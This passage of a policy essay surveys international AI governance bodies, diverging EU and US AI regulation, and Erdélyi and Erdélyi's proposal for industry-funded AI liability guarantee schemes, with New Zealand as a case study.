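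The next dialogue is due in New York on May 3 and 4, 2027. According to the Center on International Cooperation's *Connecting the IISP-AI to the Second Global Dialogue on AI* (2026), the co-chairs, from Saint Kitts and Nevis and South Korea, must also hold talks among governments to agree on "common understandings" about priorities. The results will go to a UN review of digital cooperation that September. The co-chairs of the first dialogue reported continuing differences over the "institutional forms" of AI governance, so whether the world needs a lead agency is still in dispute.

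Meanwhile, China has helped found the sort of organization that Erdélyi and Goldsmith had decided might be unnecessary. On July 16, 2026, 29 countries signed an agreement to establish the World AI Cooperation Organization in Shanghai. Xinhua's *29 countries sign agreement on establishing World AI Cooperation Organization* (2026) describes it as an independent intergovernmental organization that will promote cooperation and keep AI beneficial, safe and fair. Nothing in these aims indicates that it will have power over its members. The founders include Russia, Brazil, Serbia, Cuba and Venezuela, along with ten African and twelve Asian countries (Stan, *World AI Cooperation Organization founded in Shanghai*, 2026), but not the United States.

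The Shanghai organization is more formal on paper than the early IAIO because it rests on a treaty. But Erdélyi and Goldsmith wanted a neutral host, and China is one of the two leading AI powers. The Shanghai organization and the OECD's partnership now cover largely different groups of countries. Brazil and Serbia belong to the partnership and signed the Shanghai agreement, so they could carry ideas between the two, as intermediaries do in Shaffer's theory. They could also choose whichever forum suits them on a given question.

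### Which parts of the job are still vacant

The older bodies and the UN's new ones already perform most of the tasks planned for the IAIO's first phase:

| Task | OECD and Global Partnership | UNESCO | UN panel and dialogue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forum for governments | 46 countries and the EU | Nearly every state | Open to every state |
| Non-binding standards | Principles of 2019, updated in 2024 | Recommendation of 2021 | None yet |
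| Expert advice | More than 500 specialists | Experts drafted the recommendation | Independent assessments |
| Help for national officials | Database of policies from almost 70 countries | Readiness assessments | Shared evidence |
| Authority to divide work among organizations | None | None | None |
| Agreed test or date for moving to binding rules | None | None | None |

The last two rows matter most for the 2020 argument. A lead body was supposed to divide the work clearly among the others, but no organization has the authority to do that. The UN dialogue comes closest, since it is open to everyone and its co-chairs must look for shared priorities. However, it doesn't replace the other forums and can't tell them what to do. The OECD's merger, which both parties agreed to, removed one overlap, but the Shanghai treaty created a new one two years later.

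None of these bodies can inspect states' military uses of AI or force states to comply. Eight years after the original proposal, governments have built several versions of its soft first phase but no organization with the strong oversight planned for later.

### Did national rules diverge first?

The EU and the United States provide a test of Erdélyi and Goldsmith's warning about what would happen without early coordination. The EU's AI Act, a binding law that entered into force in August 2024, bans some uses of AI, such as certain kinds of social scoring, and sets requirements for high-risk uses, such as software that screens job applicants. Foreign companies that sell these systems in the EU must comply too.

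The United States had no comparable federal statute when the EU passed its act. President Biden had relied mainly on an executive order of October 2023, which required developers of the most powerful models to report safety tests to the government. President Trump revoked it in January 2025 and told officials to remove obstacles to American leadership in AI. In December 2025 he ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws that conflicted with this policy. A company that sells hiring software in both markets therefore faces one detailed European law and American rules that can change with an election or a court ruling.

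Erdélyi and Goldsmith correctly predicted divergence, but their remedy looks weaker than they hoped. Governments did coordinate early through soft law. The United States and many EU countries endorsed the OECD's principles in 2019, five years before the AI Act, but still took different approaches to regulation. The principles had some effect, since the act's definition of an AI system closely follows the OECD's. A shared definition saves companies some trouble, but it doesn't determine how much testing a product needs. Erdélyi and Goldsmith could fairly reply that the principles were too general and that there was no lead body to develop them, and this case can't show whether a stronger forum would have done better.

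The warning that policies are hard to withdraw proved less accurate. Trump revoked Biden's order on his first day back in office, and rejecting his predecessor's policy was part of his appeal. A statute negotiated by 27 countries is much harder to abandon. How politically difficult a policy is to reverse seems to depend more on its legal form and on who is in power than on whether the government acted early.

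### Later proposals for an agency

Other writers have continued to propose new agencies. In 2023 Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist, and Anka Reuel, a computer scientist, called for a "global, neutral, non-profit International Agency for AI" to promote governance standards. José Ignacio Hernández, a law professor, quotes them in The Regulatory Review's *A Global Administrative Law for an Era of AI* (2024) and suggests three steps toward such an agency. Countries would first collect the principles their administrative laws share, such as transparency and due process. They would then cooperate through soft law. The last step, which he calls the hardest, would be to set up an agency that could make rules and decide disputes.

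Hernández's path is close to the IAIO's and has the same gap between soft law and real powers, but he adds the shared legal principles. An agency that must give reasons for its decisions and hear the people they affect would be easier to trust with binding powers. Erdélyi and Goldsmith say little about such safeguards.

Bayer's *Proposal for an International AI Governance Organisation to Prevent Catastrophic AI Outcomes* (2025) makes nearly the opposite choice, proposing an organization that would deal only with catastrophic risks from the most advanced AI. It would leave out privacy, bias and market regulation because countries can't agree on them. Unlike the IAIO, it would have enforcement from the start. Bayer lists the 2018 and 2022 papers in her references but doesn't discuss them, so it's unclear whether they influenced her design.

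Bayer's organization would enforce its rules through companies' application programming interfaces (APIs), which let other software use a model running on a company's servers. It would license the APIs of high-risk models. If an operator broke the rules, the organization could remove it from the register, revoke access keys or name it publicly. States could veto the basic standards but not individual enforcement decisions. A rapid-response unit could meet within hours. Bayer wants the EU to start the organization because she thinks it has more credibility than the United States or China.

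This avoids the IAIO's long wait for governments to accept binding powers, but it depends heavily on companies and the countries where they are based. A company can use a dangerous model internally without offering an API. If it publishes the model for anyone to download, there is no longer a single access point to license. Bayer acknowledges that users could get around the system through unregistered APIs and closed deployments. Governments could close some of these gaps by legally requiring registration, but they would then have to agree on the kind of binding rule her design tries to avoid.

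## Compensation funds, national law and standards: Erdélyi's related work

Erdélyi and Goldsmith designed the IAIO to shape rules in advance, and they didn't say who should pay when an AI system causes harm. Erdélyi took up that question with her husband, Gábor Erdélyi, a mathematician at the University of Canterbury. In *The AI Liability Puzzle and a Fund-Based Work-Around*, Erdélyi and Erdélyi (2020) proposed AI guarantee schemes, funds that would compensate people who have little or no chance of recovering their losses in court. The AI industry would pay for at least part of these funds. In a longer journal version with the same title, Erdélyi and Erdélyi (2021) also proposed a change to liability law.

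### How foreseeability limits liability

Both versions start from foreseeability, the legal test of whether a person could reasonably have anticipated a harm. Erdélyi and Erdélyi argue that every kind of legal liability depends on it.

For contracts, they use the UN convention on international sales as a guide to general principles. Under the convention, a party that breaks a contract is liable even if it wasn't at fault. Article 74 limits damages to losses that the party foresaw, or ought to have foreseen, when it made the contract. Article 79 excuses the party if it can prove that the breach was caused by an obstacle beyond its control that it couldn't have foreseen, avoided or overcome.

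Tort law deals with harm between people who may be strangers. Under negligence, people are liable for harm they cause by failing to take reasonable care, but not for consequences that nobody could have foreseen. Strict liability doesn't require carelessness, but Erdélyi and Erdélyi think it still depends on foreseeability, because the law imposes it on people who create a danger they can recognize and control, such as keepers of animals. In common-law countries the defendant must have been able to foresee at least the type of harm.

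Most crimes require the offender to have foreseen the harm. The exceptions are strict liability offenses and offenses of unconscious negligence, where the offender should have noticed a risk but didn't. Erdélyi and Erdélyi reply that legislators must have foreseen the danger in order to write such an offense. But this changes the test from what a defendant could foresee to what a legislature foresaw in general.

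They then argue that some machine-learning systems fail the test because they learn correlations rather than reasons. In one experiment, researchers trained a system on ten pictures of wolves, all with snow in the background, and ten of huskies without snow. It then labeled huskies in snow as wolves. Another team fooled a facial recognition system with colorful glasses frames. A third made changes to a picture of a school bus that people couldn't see, and a neural network labeled it an ostrich.

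These examples don't establish much of a legal gap. The first team planted the snow on purpose, and once researchers have published an attack, developers can foresee it. A developer may know that a system will misread some pictures without being able to predict which ones. If the law requires only that the type of harm be foreseeable, a carmaker whose software sometimes misses pedestrians can foresee a collision. There is a gap when the type of harm is new, or when a court requires the defendant to have foreseen how the failure came about. Erdélyi and Erdélyi conclude that some existing AI systems fail the legal test, but they leave the case law to later research. Their point about uncertainty is stronger, because neither developers nor victims can tell in advance which version of the test a court will apply.

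### Social utility instead of strict liability

American courts often judge negligence with a formula from a 1947 opinion by Judge Learned Hand. A defendant is negligent if P × L > B, where P is the probability of a loss, L is its size and B is the cost of preventing it. Some courts elsewhere also consider the activity's social utility, U, making the test P × L > B + U. Erdélyi and Erdélyi want courts to explicitly include AI's economic and social utility in U when the harm was foreseeable.

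Suppose a developer skips a $60,000 test that would have removed a 1% chance of a $10 million loss. The expected harm is $100,000, which is more than the test would have cost, so the developer was negligent. If the court adds $50,000 for social utility to the cost of the test, the total of $110,000 exceeds the expected harm and the developer owes nothing.

Whether that is fair depends on what U measures. If the test would have delayed a useful product by a month, the value of that month belongs in the calculation. But if U is the product's entire value to society, the developer of a very useful system could skip almost any cheap precaution, even though society could have had both the product and the precaution. Erdélyi and Erdélyi describe U broadly and don't draw this distinction, though they acknowledge that courts would need new methods to measure U.

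Other scholars would make AI developers strictly liable. Erdélyi and Erdélyi object that treating all AI as dangerous would punish its use, hold back innovation and upset a balance the law has developed over time. They also think strict liability would avoid the foreseeability problem instead of solving it. The economic objection partly applies to their own fund, which would also charge the industry for harm that was nobody's fault. But a company would pay a predictable contribution into the fund rather than risk one ruinous judgment, which matters most to small companies.

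### How the guarantee schemes would work

The model comes from finance, where deposit guarantee schemes repay savers when a bank fails, and similar schemes protect investors and insurance customers. These schemes keep people confident enough to use the financial system. Erdélyi and Erdélyi expect courts to need decades to settle AI liability, and they worry that uncertainty in the meantime will deter both developers and users. They also draw on legal scholar Tracy Pearl's proposal for an American fund for victims of self-driving car crashes.

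Existing agencies would run a separate fund in each sector, such as transport or finance. AI companies would have to join, because a voluntary fund might attract mostly the riskiest ones. They would pay in advance, and riskier companies would pay more. Pearl would charge buyers as well as sellers, but Erdélyi and Erdélyi would normally not charge users or taxpayers.

People could claim from the fund if a court couldn't assign liability because the failure or the harm was unforeseeable, or if a lawsuit would be too expensive or complicated. Claimants could refuse an award and go to court, but accepting it would end their right to sue. The fund would ideally cover only substantial losses, but Erdélyi and her co-author don't suggest an amount. They also leave open a transnational scheme, although they concede that experience in finance gives reason to doubt any global plan.

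The comparison with bank deposits is limited because a deposit scheme can work out what it owes from the bank's record of each balance. An AI fund would have to decide whether the system caused the loss and how much the loss was worth. If it also had to establish that a lawsuit would fail, it would repeat much of the legal inquiry it was supposed to avoid. It could instead pay for all proven AI harm, whether or not a lawsuit would succeed, but it would then be a general no-fault scheme and cost far more.

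Some victims may also be covered by neither half of the proposal. A victim who loses in court because the judge gave weight to AI's social utility may not qualify for the fund either, because the harm was foreseeable and the case may have been simple.

### A bank whose lending system discriminates

Erdélyi and Erdélyi begin by asking whether a bank can sue the provider of a lending system that unexpectedly discriminates against customers, but they don't work through an answer. Suppose the contract promises lawful decisions. The system never sees applicants' ethnicity, but it learns from postcodes and spending habits to reject members of one minority. The bank pays rejected applicants $5 million in compensation.

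In a court applying the UN convention's principles, the bank has to prove a breach but not fault. To be excused under Article 79, the provider must show that the flaw was unforeseeable and beyond its control, which is difficult when the flaw is in its own product. It then argues under Article 74 that it couldn't have foreseen the bank's loss. But lending software is well known for discriminating through indirect clues, so a court could find the loss foreseeable even if nobody could have predicted this particular pattern. The bank would probably win unless the contract capped the provider's liability, though it might first spend years on expert evidence. Erdélyi and Erdélyi are fairly unconcerned about contracts because a provider can agree to bear the risk and charge a higher price.

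Under a guarantee scheme, the bank would send the finance regulator's fund its lending records and proof of the compensation it had paid. It would have to explain why a lawsuit was impractical, though not prove that the provider could have foreseen anything. In this case, only the cost and complexity of a lawsuit would support its explanation. If the fund offered $4 million, the bank could accept it and give up its claim, and the provider's contribution might rise the following year. Rejected applicants whom the bank hadn't compensated might also apply, so the fund would need to avoid paying twice for the same loss.

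### Would a fund make companies careless?

The main objection to the proposal is that if a bank expects a fund to cover its losses, it has less reason to check the software it buys, and the provider has less reason to test it. Erdélyi and Erdélyi acknowledge that no-fault accident schemes encourage carelessness and that paying into a fund in advance may do so too. In response, they propose charging riskier companies more. They also mention coverage limits and coinsurance, which leaves claimants with part of the loss.

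Risk-based pricing works when somebody can estimate the risk, but this fund exists largely to cover harm that nobody foresaw. Past claims would help estimate the risk from a lender that makes thousands of decisions a month, but not the risk of a rare and enormous accident. Erdélyi and Erdélyi suggest basing contributions on what claimants could win in litigation, although they propose the fund because litigation is unpredictable.

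The objection is weak when harm is unforeseeable, because nobody can take precautions against it. It is much stronger in expensive, complicated cases, where a company may have been careless and the complexity protects it. The fund could remedy this by taking over the claimant's right to sue and using it against careless companies. Erdélyi and Erdélyi note that insurers in some accident schemes have such a right, and that using it takes time and money, but they don't include it in their design. It would suit an AI fund well because the victim would already have the money and only the fund would have to wait for the lawsuit.

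### What the EU abandoned

The European Commission instead tried to make lawsuits easier to win by proposing an AI Liability Directive in September 2022. *When Less Regulation Means More Complexity* (Nannini, 2025) describes its two main tools. Courts could have ordered companies to disclose evidence about high-risk systems and, in some cases, presumed that a company's breach of the AI Act caused the system's harmful output unless the company proved otherwise. The draft covered financial loss and harms such as discrimination. The rejected loan applicants could have used it, but the bank couldn't have used it against its provider because it didn't apply to contract claims.

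The Commission announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw the draft, citing "no foreseeable agreement". France had doubted it was necessary, and Czechia had pointed out that no court cases showed a need for it. Czechia's criticism also applies to Erdélyi and Erdélyi, who don't cite a judgment in which someone harmed by AI lost because the harm was unforeseeable.

A revised Product Liability Directive remains, and member states must put it into national law by December 9, 2026. It makes companies liable without fault when defective products, including software, injure people, damage their property or corrupt their data. According to ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026), a company that sells an AI agent under its own brand will be liable for injuries but not for money the agent loses. Someone run over by a delivery robot will therefore have much the same claim anywhere in the EU, while a rejected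 loan applicant must rely on one of 27 national legal systems.

Nannini argues that this patchwork hurts small European companies more than large foreign ones, which can afford lawyers in every country. Erdélyi and Goldsmith similarly warned about friction between national rules. But the directive would have set only a minimum and let countries keep rules more favorable to victims, so companies would still have faced many differences between countries.

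The European Parliament has returned to the subject. In October, Jahangir (2026) interviewed the Italian member Brando Benifei for *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?* about the case for a new law after recent incidents with AI agents. Later that month, Stanciuc (2026) reported in *Von der Leyen's centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* that lawmakers were split. Whatever they decide, a guarantee scheme could cover the loan applicant's loss, since Erdélyi and Erdélyi don't limit it to physical harm.

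### National law before international consensus

Erdélyi's views on national law have become firmer. In August 2018 she wrote *Considerations on Regulating Artificial Intelligence in the Domestic and Global Context* (Erdélyi, 2018) for the Australian Council of Learned Academies, a body that advises on public policy. In it she repeated the IAIO proposal and suggested New Zealand or Australia as the organization's neutral host. She already considered the later step to a formal organization with regulatory powers "probably rather remote".

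For New Zealand, Erdélyi recommended some self-regulation, because governments lacked expertise and couldn't realistically control the big technology companies. The AI Forum of New Zealand, which brings together industry, academics and government, would start as a place to exchange information. It could later make and enforce rules, monitor compliance and settle disputes. If this worked, the two countries could propose a similar role for the Partnership on AI, an international industry consortium, until governments had their own arrangement. Erdélyi left the amount of state oversight, "if any", for later, which is a large omission because the companies would help run the body that polices them.

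By March 2024, Erdélyi wanted legislation that people could rely on in court, which she said required national action. In the University of Canterbury's *Maths and science-driven AI rules aim to protect society* (2024), she said it was wise to wait for some international consensus, but "we do need some binding laws that provide protection for people".

Her example was privacy law, which applies only to information that identifies a person. AI can find connections between merged datasets and identify people in data that was anonymous when it was collected. *Data Fusion Challenges Privacy* (2021) discusses the same problem through Cambridge Analytica, the consulting firm that built a model to infer people's personalities from their Facebook data and used it to influence swing voters in 2016. An international guideline might discourage this, but it wouldn't give voters grounds to sue.

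Her call for national law departs from the 2018 proposal, in which governments were to talk before committing themselves. The liability papers show the change in progress. In the 2020 version, Erdélyi and Erdélyi called issues like AI "impossible to effectively regulate by isolated national measures". A year later, they wrote only that coordination works far better, and accepted national measures with some degree of coordination.

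It fits her 2019 essay much better, because in that essay national frameworks come first and supply the material for the international one. National courts would also give individuals a remedy, which the early IAIO couldn't. The drawback is that countries will write different laws and then have to reconcile them. This drawback is small for New Zealand, because few foreign companies will redesign a product around its law. The same advice would be riskier for the United States or the EU.

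### New Zealand in 2026

New Zealand hasn't followed her advice. Erdélyi and Erdélyi (2024) surveyed the country's regulatory initiatives in *AI regulation* and called it a latecomer with no overall AI strategy or AI-specific legislation. The government had already decided against a broad new law. In a July 2024 Cabinet paper, described in Technology's Legal Edge's *From innovation to implementation* (2024), it promised a "light-touch, proportionate and risk-based approach", with new rules only to unlock innovation or address acute risks.

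New Zealand published its AI strategy in July 2025, the last OECD country to do so. The strategy encourages businesses to adopt AI and contains no regulations, according to The Spinoff's *If AI is about to upend everything, where's all the AI policy?*, which found in August 2026 that political parties had proposed little else. Simpson Grierson's *Regulating AI in New Zealand and abroad* reports that more than twenty experts have called for regulation and an oversight body in an open letter. New Zealand does, however, have a binding privacy code on biometric data, such as face scans.

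New Zealand still had no AI-specific legislation in July 2026, according to Massey and Ferrier (2026) in *AI Regulation*. They add that New Zealand companies with customers abroad may already have to obey foreign AI laws. These companies are in the position Erdélyi and Goldsmith described in 2018, subject to rules from governments that don't answer to them.

An AI guarantee scheme would have an unusual role in New Zealand, which has had a no-fault scheme for accidental injuries since 1974. That scheme replaces most lawsuits for compensation, and a person injured by a self-driving car can already claim under it. A new fund would mainly help people with financial losses or complaints about discrimination and privacy, much the same group that the EU's product liability rules leave out.

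### Standards and definitions

Erdélyi has belonged to the OECD's expert group on AI and its working group on classifying AI systems. She has also been involved with ISO and IEEE, which write technical standards, but she has published little about standard-setting. Her most relevant published argument is about how to define AI. Erdélyi and Erdélyi support a general definition, such as the OECD's, for consistency, but want regulators to add narrower ones for particular technologies.

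This matters for liability because a system that follows readable logical rules usually raises fewer foreseeability problems than a neural network, although each system's design and complexity also matter. Regulators would have to keep revising the narrower definitions as the technology changed, which a standards body can usually do faster than a legislature.
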